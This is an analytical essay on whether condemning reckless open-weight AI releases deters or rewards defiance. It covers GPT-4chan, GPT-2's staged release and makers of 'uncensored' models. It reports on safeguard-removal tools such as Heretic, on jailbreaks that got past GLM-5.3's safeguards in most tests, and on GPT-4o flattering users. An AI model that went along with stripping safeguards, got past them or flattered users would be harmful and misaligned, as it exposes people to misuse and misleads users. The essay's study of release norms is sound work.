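# Does condemning reckless AI releases make defiance prestigious?

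## What is condemned, who condemns it and who is listening

An AI safety norm is a shared expectation, whether or not it is law, about how developers should test, safeguard and release AI models. Some people break these norms openly, for example by publishing a model they trained to produce abuse, or by stripping the safeguards from someone else's model and putting the result online. Researchers, companies and officials sometimes respond with condemnation, meaning they say publicly that the act or the person is wrong. Critics tend to call such a release reckless, and its defenders usually dispute the word. The effect of condemnation on later behaviour is uncertain. It could restrain the person and others like them, but it could also make them more determined, or make them heroes to an audience that dislikes their critics.

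The release of GPT-4chan in June 2022 drew both condemnation and praise. Yannic Kilcher, an AI researcher with a large YouTube following, made the model by training an existing language model further on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where many users post racist and misogynist abuse. He described it as "the most horrible model on the internet", let bots write more than 30,000 posts with it, and put it on Hugging Face, a platform from which anyone can download AI models. Andrey Kurenkov, one of the critics, describes the case in The Gradient (2022). The safety researcher Lauren Oakden-Rayner objected within hours, other researchers joined in, and later that month hundreds of people in the field signed a statement condemning the deployment. Kilcher's audience liked his video about the model, and some Twitter users thanked him for it. By the time Hugging Face shut off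 access, people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times and several had posted copies elsewhere.

The release of GPT-4chan followed much the same social pattern as the releases at issue in 2026, but the models differ in one respect. Kilcher trained a model to be offensive, while the makers of uncensored models take an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (its weights) anyone can download, run and modify, and alter it so that it rarely refuses a request.

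### Where the release norms came from

In early 2019, AI researchers expected one another to publish their code and models along with their papers. OpenAI broke with this norm on 14 February, when it announced a language model called GPT-2 but published only a small version, citing the risk of malicious use. That version had 117 million parameters, and the largest had 1.5 billion. In May the company described its plan as "staged release", meaning it would publish larger versions one at a time and watch what people did with each before deciding on the next.

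Shevlane's doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. Shevlane found that the motive was partly symbolic. A senior member of OpenAI said the field had to start changing its publication norms early, or it would not be ready to change them when the models became dangerous.

The plan depended on restraint from people who had no obligation to OpenAI. Training a similar model cost perhaps $25,000 to $50,000 in computing, so many groups could do it. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI built Grover, a model that wrote fake news articles, and withheld its largest version from the public until September. Its lead author did not think it dangerous, but worried that immediate release might "rub people the wrong way". The prospect of disapproval therefore had some influence even on someone who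 doubted the danger. Other groups did not wait. Two graduate students at Brown University published a replica of the full-size GPT-2 in August, and a team at the software company Salesforce published a slightly larger model in September. OpenAI released its own largest version in November. Shevlane judges the episode a partial success that gained four to seven months.

Advocates of openness used scorn before today's critics of AI releases did. In 2019, much of it was directed at the cautious side. Researchers mocked OpenAI for treating a small technical advance as a danger, and many suspected it of hyping its own work. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, told Shevlane the default was "publish everything or we will make fun of you".

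### What the norms ask now, and whom they bind

Under present norms, a developer should test a model before publishing its weights, test it again after deliberate tampering, and try it with a limited group before releasing it to everyone. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why open weights need this extra care. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively, and the company went back to the earlier one. Developers cannot do that once other people have downloaded a model's weights. Users can also switch off any filter around a downloaded model and, with enough further training, undo the safeguards inside it.

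Some developers of open-weight models have adopted parts of this. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai held back the weights of its GLM-5.3 model for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. This was a staged release, though shorter than GPT-2's, which took nine months. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, published a policy on 3 December 2026 under which a model cleared for use as an online service now needs separate clearance before its weights are published. The company will compare each candidate with the strongest model that people can already download and with the leading closed models, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

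The heads of leading American AI companies signed an accord with President Trump in September 2026 that commits them to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to read the audits. The steps are voluntary, though Trump called them "morally binding", according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article doesn't list Z.ai or DeepSeek among the signatories, and *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese.

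The individual who downloads such a model and modifies it has signed nothing. Z.ai published GLM-5.3 under the MIT licence, which lets recipients modify and redistribute the work, so removing the model's safeguards does not breach the developer's terms. Laws against hacking or fraud still apply, but to a different person who commits those crimes later.

Enforcement is limited and comes mostly from gatekeepers, meaning the hosts, funders, employers and payment firms whose cooperation a release needs or benefits from. Their rules are often unclear. Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems or writing malicious code, but a model can lack safeguards without having been designed for either. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the platform had removed one altered GLM-5.3 that its maker advertised for cyberattacks but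 had left similar ones up. The company did not explain why it treated them differently.

A gatekeeper's refusal still matters when copies of a model exist elsewhere. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a model's availability from people's practical ability to use it. The graphics processors needed to run one large open-weight model from Meta cost at least $200,000, so most people who want to use a model that size depend on somebody else's machines. Nobody can recall the weights, so condemnation can only affect what other people, including gatekeepers, do next.

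### Who condemns, and who objects to the condemning

Those who condemn reckless releases include academics, safety researchers, security executives and, increasingly, rival developers. In September 2026 Anthropic, which sells access to closed models, reported that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of its simulated tests. It said these "lax safeguards" gave malicious actors significantly more capability. Wright (2026), in *AI's ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, sees at least half of the alarm over open weights as a matter of domestic commercial rivalry. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, had published a letter in July defending open weights. Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face endorsed it, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not.

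Huang was defending the publication of weights, not the removal of safeguards. The two are easily confused because publishing a model's weights makes it possible to remove its safeguards. Z.ai told the reporters Baptista and Chen that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. An outsider can believe that Anthropic's measurements are correct and still notice that Anthropic benefits from them.

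### Three communities

Three groups in the audience are most likely to side with the people being condemned. The first, accelerationists, want AI development to go as fast as possible, often under the label e/acc, short for "effective accelerationism". This is an opinion about pace and policy, and a person can hold it without ever having worked with a model's weights. It is unrelated to the violent far-right movement also called accelerationism, whose adherents hope to hasten society's collapse through terrorism and racial conflict.

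Jailbreakers get a model to answer requests its developer trained it to refuse. They do this without altering the model, so they can work on closed systems, which users reach only through the company's own service. Some do it for sport and some to cause harm. Others do it as security work, which developers encourage. Anthropic, for example, runs a programme through which security researchers can submit jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model for review. A jailbreaker can earn credit by submitting a jailbreak to the company, or applause by posting the same one on a forum.

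Makers of uncensored models need open weights to start from and usually a host for the result. According to Stokel-Walker, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 of their models in July 2026. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a safeguard-removal tool called Heretic, calls safety training "censorship" and says that removing it just "turns a model into an answering machine", while other makers advertise their models for attacks on computer systems. The name Heretic suggests some pleasure in defying orthodoxy, though a name is weak evidence of anyone's motives.

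One person can belong to all three groups, and distrust of companies that decide what users may ask probably helps connect them. But a jailbreaker may be a safety researcher who wants AI to slow down, and someone who wants an uncensored model for writing crime fiction may have no view on the pace of AI. The groups also face different risks, since a company can close a jailbreaker's account and a host can delete a maker's page, while an accelerationist who only argues online risks neither.

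### Provocation, prestige and net backfire

Reactance, a term the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced in the 1960s, is a person's motivation to restore a freedom they feel is threatened. Stigma is a lasting loss of standing that condemnation can bring to a person, an act or a group. Prestige is the standing that people grant to someone they admire. Stigma and prestige both depend on the audience, so one public statement can lower a developer's standing among academics and raise it among his followers.

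Three possible results of condemnation are easy to confuse:

- The provocation effect: condemnation makes a person want to do the condemned thing more. Reactance is the obvious mechanism.
- The prestige effect: condemnation by outsiders raises a person's standing inside a group.
- Net backfire: condemnation leads to more of the condemned conduct overall than there would have been without it.

Net backfire means that condemnation increases the total amount of the conduct. It does not follow from provocation, which concerns one person's motives, or from prestige, which concerns one group's esteem. Suppose ten people have each made an uncensored model, and six of them would publish if nobody said anything. Researchers then condemn a release of this kind. One of the four who meant to keep their models private publishes out of defiance, and a forum celebrates her for it. Three of the original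 six drop the idea, because an employer might see it or because the host has tightened its rules. Four models are published instead of six, so condemnation has reduced the conduct despite provoking one person and earning her prestige.

Criticism can also backfire on net without prompting defiance or admiration, if it merely tells people that a model exists and what to search for. The net effect also depends on whether one counts releases or downloads, since criticism could reduce the number of releases and still do harm overall if each remaining release were downloaded much more.

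Leahy's story comes close to a real case of provocation and prestige without net backfire. In June 2019 he announced that he had replicated the largest GPT-2 and would publish it unless someone changed his mind. He told Shevlane that making a thing off limits makes it "more enticing", and that OpenAI's secrecy had made replication cool and attention-grabbing. He thought most people who responded to his announcement favoured release. OpenAI's head of policy then talked to him patiently about misuse, but only partly persuaded him. Next, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation Leahy admired, argued that this model mattered little but that a habit of caution would matter a great deal later. Leahy changed his mind at once and kept the model private. He had been enticed by a company withholding something, not by anyone condemning him, and private argument stopped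 him. The case shows that someone can be tempted by what is off limits, have supporters and still not publish, though it cannot show how common that is.

### Why popularity after condemnation proves little

GPT-4chan drew both condemnation and a large audience, but that doesn't show that the condemnation brought in the audience. Kilcher's video about it got 143,000 views, making it his fifth most watched. A shocking release by a well-known YouTuber would have drawn viewers anyway, and the shock also drew the critics. The most provocative releases get the most condemnation and the most attention, so the two will rise together even if neither affects the other.

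Expected attention can also cause condemnation, since critics do not spend their time on releases that nobody will see. Oakden-Rayner raised the alarm partly because Kilcher's channel was large, warning that the model was "gonna get traffic". Fortune (2022) reported on 10 June that Hugging Face had cut off access, and the signed statement began to circulate on 21 June, so the statement cannot have caused any of the 1,400 downloads. The earlier criticism on Twitter might have caused some of them.

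Kurenkov concluded in The Gradient that provocation was "either a desired or an expected outcome" of the project. If a developer releases a model to cause outrage, the condemnation they expect has already motivated the release, so silence from critics in that one case would change little. A settled habit of silence, however, might remove the reward. Download counts after a scandal can't show the effect of either kind of silence.

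Defiance is also easier to observe than restraint. A defiant release leaves a web page, a download count and an argument on social media, but a developer who reads criticism of someone else and quietly deletes a half-finished model leaves no public trace. Leahy's decision is visible only because he announced his plan before he dropped it. Measuring the effect of condemnation would require comparing similar releases, some condemned and some ignored for reasons unrelated to how provocative they were, and counting the releases by other people that followed each one.

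## The view that condemnation makes defiance admirable

Without such a comparison, people who expect condemnation to backfire have to argue from how groups award esteem. They argue that when AI safety researchers publicly attack a developer, communities that distrust those researchers conclude that he must be brave or important and think better of him, and that others who want the same admiration then have a reason to provoke attacks too. Some people who have made parts of this argument fear AI themselves and were trying to dissuade their allies from denouncing people.

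### A dispute among people who fear AI

In June 2025 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), urged people who fear AI to say what they believe "loudly and often". MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025) is based on the observation that listeners are more likely to treat a belief as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it. Soares was writing about claims of danger rather than blame, but on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who fear AI, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that courage also meant stigmatising the people who build AI. Soares thought the question of whether those people are evil would distract from the discussion, but the argument ran to dozens of comments.

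One commenter objected that calling people evil forces a "moral-duel" on everyone watching. Onlookers have to decide whether the accused or the accuser is the bad one, and both lose some standing in the process. Which of them runs out of standing first depends on how many people already agree with the accuser. The commenter gave the example of eating meat, which disapproval does seem to deter in parts of India where most people are vegetarian. Where few people think eating meat is wrong, a vegan who calls meat eaters evil may only damage veganism. A movement with 1% support needs its credibility to recruit, so it can't risk the duel as a movement with 90% support can.

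Miller answered that people worried about AI are already a majority but don't know it. This confused the commenter, because the movement looked tiny even though 55% of Americans in one survey agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority and only 12% disagreed. Another participant pointed out a flaw in the comparison with meat. Nearly everyone eats meat, so attacking meat eaters means attacking the audience, but hardly anyone in the audience builds advanced AI. The commenter accepted the point, but called attacks on individual researchers "sort of untested", since campaigns against nuclear weapons, tobacco and the like had targeted companies, chief executives and politicians.

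This exchange was about staff at large AI companies, so it applies to makers of uncensored models only by analogy. A safety researcher might win the duel in the eyes of the general public but lose it in the eyes of a forum for uncensored models. Even then, the argument shows only that the accuser loses influence on the forum. The accused gains prestige only if the members admire him because of the attack, and they might ignore it.

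An OpenAI researcher who works on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what people intend, joined the thread as one of the people Miller wanted to stigmatise and doubted that the tactic would work. Other commenters had been discussing Adolf Eichmann, an organiser of the Holocaust, as a test of what makes a person evil. The researcher, who had lost much of their extended family in the Holocaust, said such comparisons did not make them want to deal with the people who drew the comparisons. An early version of the comment called being ostracised by those people "a nice bonus".

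This researcher also claimed to take the risks of AI very seriously and to welcome conversation with people who disagreed. If so, the rhetoric alienated someone whom the critics had a good chance of persuading. But the reply is weak evidence of backfire, because a target of stigma has an obvious interest in convincing critics to drop it, and people often misjudge what influences them. The researcher described not caring about the critics' esteem but did not report gaining anyone else's. A commenter who helps make Anthropic's models more capable came a little closer to explaining how condemnation could earn someone esteem, arguing that talk of evil sounds "obviously disingenuous" to anyone who knows the people in question. That would explain why friends discount an accusation, but not why they would admire the accused.

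In *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety*, Andrew Critch (2026) extends the worry from individuals to groups. He separates conflict, which two sides may be able to settle, from enmity, in which neither side expects to gain by dealing with the other. Even a true statement can promote enmity. His public example is a post to Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI wrote that the heads of AI companies would discard Hegseth "like used toilet paper" if they could. Critch argues that once each side assumes the other is acting in bad faith, both stop looking for arrangements they could accept, and catastrophe becomes more likely. He also noticed that none of the top-ranked replies questioned whether the post was helpful. Condemners, too, have an audience on their own side that may reward them for hostility.

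Several readers disagreed with Critch. One pointed out that enmity is often one-sided, so a group that declines to treat its enemy as an enemy can end up worse off. Another thought that people who insist on building something lethal need to be restrained, and that there is nothing to negotiate. Mike Levine, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to the idea that AI safety advocates created their own enemies, as if those enemies had no earlier grievance. If he is right, some of the hostility that looks like a response to condemnation predates it.

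### Groups that reverse the usual standards

The sociologist Albert Cohen described the sort of group in which condemnation would earn admiration. In *Delinquent Boys* (1955), he asked why members of working-class gangs in American cities stole things they had no use for and broke things for fun. He answered that they lacked status. Teachers judged the boys by middle-class standards such as ambition, self-control and good manners. Their upbringing had not prepared them to meet these standards, so they did badly, and they could not escape being judged. A boy in that position can join others like him and adopt standards by which they all do well. Cohen thought the gangs did this by reversing the school's standards and approving of acts because the school considered them wrong, so that a teacher's disapproval showed a boy what would impress his friends.

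An AI community of this kind would admire a release because safety researchers objected to it. Cohen's explanation fits makers of uncensored models imperfectly, since people who can modify a large AI model have a skill that employers pay for and do not obviously lack other ways to gain status. In 1957, Gresham Sykes and David Matza also challenged his account of gangs. They argued that delinquents mostly share conventional values, often feel guilty, and use excuses to ease the guilt, one of which is to condemn the people condemning them. The public arguments for uncensored models fit this account better. When Weidmann, the developer of Heretic, complains of "censorship", he appeals to free expression, which most of his critics also value. Someone who defends himself by appealing to his critics' values probably still cares what they think.

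In *Outsiders* (1963), Howard Becker argued that no act is deviant in itself. Groups create deviance by making rules and applying them to particular people. Once someone is labelled deviant, the label can outweigh everything else that others know about him. Employers and old friends withdraw, so he turns to people with the same label, who already have justifications for what they do and know how to keep doing it without trouble. In Becker's account, someone who broke a rule once as an experiment can end up building his life around breaking it. Becker drew on his studies of marijuana users and dance musicians, and had been a dance musician himself.

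Becker's account would fit a student who publishes one uncensored model out of curiosity, is called a menace by researchers, loses his collaborators and finds that only a forum of other makers will talk to him. A reply to Critch made much the same argument without mentioning Becker. It advised critics not to write to a person's "identity slot", because someone who has been told that they are a murderer may feel free to do other things that angry strangers call murder. People who might have changed that person's mind may also decide that there is no point in trying. The group does not have to admire defiance for this to happen, as long as it still accepts the student when others do not.

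### One developer, two audiences

A simple formula can represent a developer who cares about two audiences. Call the members of his own community insiders and everyone else outsiders, and let *c* be the strength of the condemnation. Condemnation then changes his payoff from releasing a model by

*w*<sub>I</sub> · *g*(*c*) − *w*<sub>O</sub> · *h*(*c*)

Here *g*(*c*) is the esteem he gains among insiders and *h*(*c*) is the esteem he loses among outsiders. The weights *w*<sub>I</sub> and *w*<sub>O</sub> measure how much he cares about each. Condemnation encourages him when the whole expression is positive, which means that *w*<sub>I</sub>*g* is greater than *w*<sub>O</sub>*h*. Put as a ratio, the condition is

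*w*<sub>I</sub> / *w*<sub>O</sub> > *h*(*c*) / *g*(*c*)

If the two weights add up to 1, this is the same as *w*<sub>I</sub> > *h* / (*g* + *h*).

Suppose a developer who is denounced gains 4 units of esteem among insiders and loses 5 among outsiders. An academic might give insiders' esteem a weight of 0.2 and outsiders' a weight of 0.8. His net change is 0.2 × 4 − 0.8 × 5 = −3.2, so the denunciation deters him. A regular on a forum for uncensored models might have the opposite weights. His net change is 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = +2.2, so the same denunciation encourages him, even though he loses more esteem outside than he gains inside. With these numbers, denunciation encourages any developer who gives insiders a weight above 5/9, or about 0.56.

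In these terms, Becker's argument is that the weights can shift. Suppose the academic publishes anyway, his department shuns him, and he comes to rely on the forum for company. Once his weights reach 0.6 for insiders and 0.4 for outsiders, the change becomes 2.4 − 2.0 = +0.4, so a denunciation that would have deterred him a year earlier now slightly encourages him.

Mild and severe condemnation may have opposite effects. Insiders' admiration might level off, because a tenth denunciation adds little to the standing of someone they already admire, while the losses outside keep growing as the news reaches employers and funders. For example, let *g* be 4√*c* and *h* be 5*c*, which gives the same 4 and 5 as before when *c* is 1. The forum regular's change is then 3.2√*c* − *c*, which rises until *c* is about 2.6, then falls, and turns negative when *c* passes about 10.2. Under these assumptions,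 condemnation encourages him unless it is very severe. But the outside losses could just as well level off first, since an employer can fire someone only once, and then severe condemnation, rather than mild, would encourage him.

The formula also leaves out gatekeepers. If condemnation persuades a host to delete a maker's page, the maker loses his distribution even if he doesn't care what the host thinks of him. A practical loss worth more than 2.2 units would outweigh the forum regular's gain.

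### Why insiders might value a sacrifice

*An Economic Analysis of "Acting White"* (Austen-Smith and Fryer, 2005) introduced the idea of one act that sends signals to two audiences. It was meant to explain reports that some Black American students accuse classmates who work hard at school of "acting white". In the model, employers and peers both see how much education a student gets. Employers use it to judge how productive the student will be, while peers use it to judge whether the student will stand by them in difficult times, since someone with excellent prospects elsewhere has more reason to leave. The conflict arises only because both groups draw conclusions from the same choice, since employers don't care about the student's friendships and peers don't object to hard work or wealth as such.

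In the outcome Austen-Smith and Fryer derive, the ablest students get a lot of education and their peers reject them. Students of middling ability all get the same amount of education, and their peers accept them. Some of them would have studied more if they had no peers to impress. When jobs outside the group improve, more students leave it, and those who remain get even less education.

Unlike the weighted sum above, their model treats peer approval as a choice to accept or reject a student, and it includes a reason for that choice. Makers of uncensored models might admire a condemned colleague for a similar reason. If he publishes under his own name and the criticism ruins his chance of working at a leading AI company, other makers can be fairly sure that he will not leave them to work there. In that case *g* depends on *h*, because his loss outside the group earns him esteem inside it.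 A denunciation that does him no harm would not be evidence of his loyalty. Neither would one aimed at a pseudonym, unless insiders know who is behind it and what he gave up.

*An Empirical Analysis of 'Acting White'* (Fryer and Torelli, 2005) examined the school version by comparing students' popularity with their grades. The link between the two differed by race, and the difference was larger among high achievers and in schools with more contact between races. Fryer and Torelli found no such effect in predominantly Black schools or in private schools. These patterns fitted two-audience signalling best, and contradicted the theory that Black students have an "oppositional culture" which rejects academic success. Other researchers dispute that the effect exists. Austen-Smith and Fryer cite a 1998 study by Cook and Ludwig in which Black high achievers were no less popular than Black low achievers,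 but they think the study should have tested whether the link between grades and popularity differs by race.

If Fryer and Torelli are right, peers can punish success without having reversed their values, which is a reason not to apply Cohen's account to every such group. The finding also suggests, tentatively, that sacrifice in AI should impress insiders most where they mix with people from the leading companies and could plausibly join them. People in an isolated forum, where nobody has such offers, have less reason to ask each other for proof of loyalty. But schoolchildren choosing friends differ greatly from adults publishing software, so the parallel deserves little weight until someone has tested it.

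### From one developer to the total

Whether condemnation backfires on net depends on whether it causes more developers to release their models than it stops. A developer's starting payoff is the fun, money and usefulness he would get from releasing a model if nobody condemned anything, minus the trouble of publishing it. He releases the model if his total payoff is above zero.

With the numbers above, an academic whose starting payoff is 2 ends up at −1.2 and decides not to publish. A forum regular who starts at −1 ends up at 1.2 and publishes. Condemnation stops academics who start between 0 and 3.2 from publishing, and it leads forum regulars who start between −2.2 and 0 to publish. It doesn't change what anyone else does.

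The result therefore depends on how many people of each type are in those ranges. The table assumes that developers' starting payoffs are evenly spread near zero, so "10 academics" means ten with a starting payoff between 0 and 1, ten more between 1 and 2, and so on.

| Developers per unit of payoff | Academics who stop | Forum regulars who start | Change in releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 academics, 10 forum regulars | 32 | 22 | −10 |
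| 10 academics, 20 forum regulars | 32 | 44 | +12 |
| 10 academics, 5 forum regulars | 32 | 11 | −21 |

Condemnation increases releases here only if undecided forum regulars outnumber undecided academics by about 1.45 to 1 (3.2 divided by 2.2). The size of each community is a poor guide to this ratio, because most academics in AI would never publish an uncensored model and the keenest forum regulars would publish one regardless. Condemnation may delight those regulars without changing what they do, so a forum could have thousands of members who cheer every denunciation but very few whose decision depends on one.

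### Stigma and the half-hearted

Condemnation might also change who stays in a community and how hard they work for it. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) tried to explain why religious groups with strange requirements and apparently wasteful prohibitions do so well. He treated religion as something people produce together, so that each member benefits when the others take part more. Half-hearted members enjoy the singing, the company and the help in hard times but contribute little. If there are many of them, the committed members get less out of belonging and may leave. Iannaccone showed that rational members can be better off in a group that requires stigma and sacrifice.

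Carvalho's *Religious Clubs* (2018) illustrates free-riding with San Francisco's Summer of Love. In 1967 college students gathered there to build a community with free food, clothing and medical care. When they returned the next year, many others came only for the free things, and the movement collapsed. Carvalho describes two ways in which stigma could prevent this. It screens out people who want only the benefits, because they won't shave their heads or follow a peculiar diet to get them. It also makes life outside the group less rewarding, so those who remain shift their time and money towards the group. Econlib's *Religious Fundamentalism and the Art of Motorcycle Club Maintenance* describes the same pattern in motorcycle clubs and in elite universities, where professors often look down on colleagues who do outside consulting.

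Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2013), in *Endogenous Group Formation Via Unproductive Costs*, tested the theory in a laboratory, where no shared faith could explain the result. Each player in a group of four divided ten tokens between a private account and a group account. In the ordinary game, each private token earned its owner 1 experimental dollar, and each group token earned all four players 0.40. Giving a token to the group therefore cost the giver 0.60 but earned the group 1.60 in total. In the sacrifice version, players first chose a lower return on private tokens, between 0.55 and 0.95. The experimenters grouped players who had made similar choices and applied each group's average choice to all four members.

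The money lost this way went to nobody, and a purely selfish player would still have kept every token. But at a private return of 0.55, a player loses only 0.15 by giving a token. Players who chose large sacrifices were grouped with others willing to cooperate, and they contributed more. Their expected earnings also rose, although they ran a greater risk of losing out than players in low-sacrifice groups.

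If condemnation works like a shaved head, it would drive casual members out of the uncensored-model community and leave a smaller, more dedicated one. The total number of models published could then rise or fall. Suppose 100 makers publish two models each, and condemnation drives out 60 of them. If the remaining 40 publish four each, the total falls from 200 to 160. If they publish six each, it rises to 240. To keep the total at 200, they would have to publish five each, two and a half times as many as before.

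Iannaccone's theory does not fit this case exactly. The sects he had in mind impose the stigma through their own rules, which they can relax if they lose too many people. A community that outsiders condemn cannot adjust the stigma this way. Free riders also burden it less. The visitors of 1968 used up food and shelter, but someone who downloads a model leaves it intact for everyone else. Screening would help mainly with scarce resources, such as volunteers' time, money for computing and trust among people who share unpublished work.

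A later extension of the theory by Carvalho and Koyama, which Carvalho summarises, gives some reason to expect the opposite response. It allows members to contribute either time or money. Strict, stigmatising rules work best for groups whose members can earn little outside, because the rules bring in more of the members' time. Groups whose members can earn high wages do better by relaxing the rules, letting members mix with the wider society and collecting donations. AI developers can earn very high wages, so by this reasoning an accelerationist group that depends on well-paid supporters might see notoriety as a drawback and try to look respectable.

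### What nobody has measured

The whole case depends on *g*, the esteem a developer gains among insiders when outsiders condemn him. Both its size and its positive sign in the worked example (+4) are assumptions. It could be negative, since insiders might think less of a developer whose stunt leads a host to tighten its rules for all of them. The closest AI evidence of a gain is Leahy's account of replicating GPT-2, but nobody had condemned him.

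Esteem among insiders can be measured. Fryer and Torelli estimated a student's popularity by counting how many schoolmates listed that student as a friend. Someone studying uncensored models could track a maker's standing among other makers by counting links to his work, requests to collaborate and people who build on his releases. They could then compare any change after a denunciation with the change for similar makers whom nobody denounced. Counting all the maker's followers would not be enough, because that would include journalists, critics and people who had only heard about the dispute.

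Insiders may also be rewarding optimism rather than defiance. While working at OpenAI, Richard Ngo complained in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* of "optimism-signalling" among accelerationists, by which he meant displays of optimism that no longer tracked anything useful. If optimism is what earns esteem among them, an optimistic essay about progress would work as well as releasing a forbidden model and would demand much less of its author.

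Skill is a more obvious reason than defiance to admire jailbreakers and makers of uncensored models. Removing a model's refusals without making it less capable takes some ability, and other makers can download the result and judge it. If they admire only the workmanship, then *g* is zero however strong the condemnation, and the formula reduces to −*w*<sub>O</sub>*h*. Condemnation could then deter people or have no effect, but it could not encourage them through esteem.

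It would be hard to tell admiration for skill from admiration for defiance by watching successful releases, because condemnation can advertise skill. A critic who reports that a modified model answers almost every dangerous request is also confirming that the modification worked. Insiders who then praise the maker may be admiring either the quality of the work or the offence it gave. A badly made model that safety researchers denounced loudly would be more informative, since only people who admire defiance would celebrate it.

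## The view that stigma restrains more people than it provokes

Even if insiders admire defiance, condemnation could still reduce reckless releases, because most of the people a developer depends on are not insiders. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who called for stigmatising the people who build AI, made this case in a May 2023 essay and returned to it in comments in 2025. He was writing about companies that hope to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work, so only part of his reasoning applies to hobbyists who alter models.

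### Miller's case

Miller wrote the essay for a contest that asked how likely AGI was by 2043. He thought forecasters worried about how hard the technical problem was and took the supply of money and talent for granted, when a moral backlash could cut off both. He expected job losses, sexual uses of AI or violence to set off the backlash. He argued that people's disgust at a trade they think is evil then spreads to its investors and suppliers.

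In 2025 Miller added a reason for condemning people as well as acts. People usually direct moral judgements at somebody rather than at an abstract force such as competition between companies. If a mother says a stranger is endangering her children but doesn't condemn the stranger, the neighbours will doubt that there is any danger. He thinks AI safety advocates make the same mistake when they warn of extinction but stay friendly with the people they say are risking it. He would let those people redeem themselves by leaving the industry and telling the public what they saw there.

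Another participant objected that a person can do an evil thing without being evil, and that calling him evil makes it harder for him to change his mind gradually. Miller replied that ten years of respectful conversation had not slowed the companies down. That reply is weaker when applied to makers of uncensored models, since people have been making them for only a few years.

Miller also holds that formal rules need informal stigma behind them. A law restrains people only if police and other officials are willing to use force against those who break it, and he doubts they would be willing unless they thought the law was morally right. He points out that countries agreed to ban chemical weapons after the First World War had made them horrifying, and that bans on human cloning came easily once the public found the idea repugnant. American laws against cannabis, by contrast, weakened as the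 stigma faded. Stigma also makes monitoring easier, because people report conduct that disgusts them.

These examples show that disapproval and law moved together, but not that disapproval came first or was what restrained people. A ban can itself lead people to think something is wrong. The argument still matters for reckless releases because the norms against them are mostly voluntary. If Miller is right, a law against stripping a model's safeguards would achieve little in a country where most people thought doing so was harmless.

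### A majority that may not know it is one

The warning about a "moral-duel" was based on the assumption that the accusers are a small minority. Miller answers that they belong to a majority whose members don't know how large it is. Game theorists call this a common-knowledge problem. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. People can share an opinion for years without it being common knowledge that they do.

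At a hypothetical company that hosts AI models, 70 of the 100 employees think it should take down a model advertised for fraud, but each will say so only if she expects at least half her colleagues to speak up too. Each guesses that about 40 agree with her, so they all keep quiet, and the silence makes the guess look right. If someone privately emails every employee the true figure, each learns that 70 agree, but as far as she can tell the others still think it is 40 and will stay silent, so she does too. If someone instead announces the figure at a meeting, where they can all see each other hear it, the 70 can speak.

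Mildenberger and Tingley make a similar point about politics in *Beliefs about Climate Beliefs* (2017). Taking part burdens the individual, while the benefit depends on what the group does, so a person's willingness to act may depend on what she thinks others believe.

Worry about AI is widespread in the United States. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the same poll, 86% said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% said they should not. Thirty percent wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September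 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, in which 64% of adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, also from September, found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

Quinnipiac also found that more people were worried about humans using AI to do harm (52%) than about AI agents doing harm on their own (33%), and misuse by humans is the main danger of a model that rarely refuses. But 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. This distrust helps Miller, who wants to stigmatise those leaders, but it also helps makers of uncensored models who say that such companies should not decide what people may ask.

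People who worry about AI may still not be ready to shun anyone. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. This fits Miller's guess that unemployment would help start a backlash. However, people who have lost jobs to AI will probably blame a large company before they blame a stranger who altered a free model.

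The polls also leave half of Miller's claim untested, because they measure what people think about AI but not what they suppose everyone else thinks. Researchers have measured both for climate change. In *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*, Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) asked 6,119 Americans to estimate public support for several policies. About 67% of the public supported a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, but the average guess was 37%. For building wind and solar power on public land, actual support was 80% and the average guess was 43%. Residents of every state guessed too low, as did Democrats and Republicans.

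Correcting such a mistake may not change much. Sandra Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, found that people in 11 countries underestimated how many others believed in human-caused climate change. Telling them the real figure made them slightly more willing to voice their own opinion but had little other effect. One possible reason is that each participant learned the figure alone, as with the private emails. Another is that people who already agree with a cause have other reasons for not acting on it.

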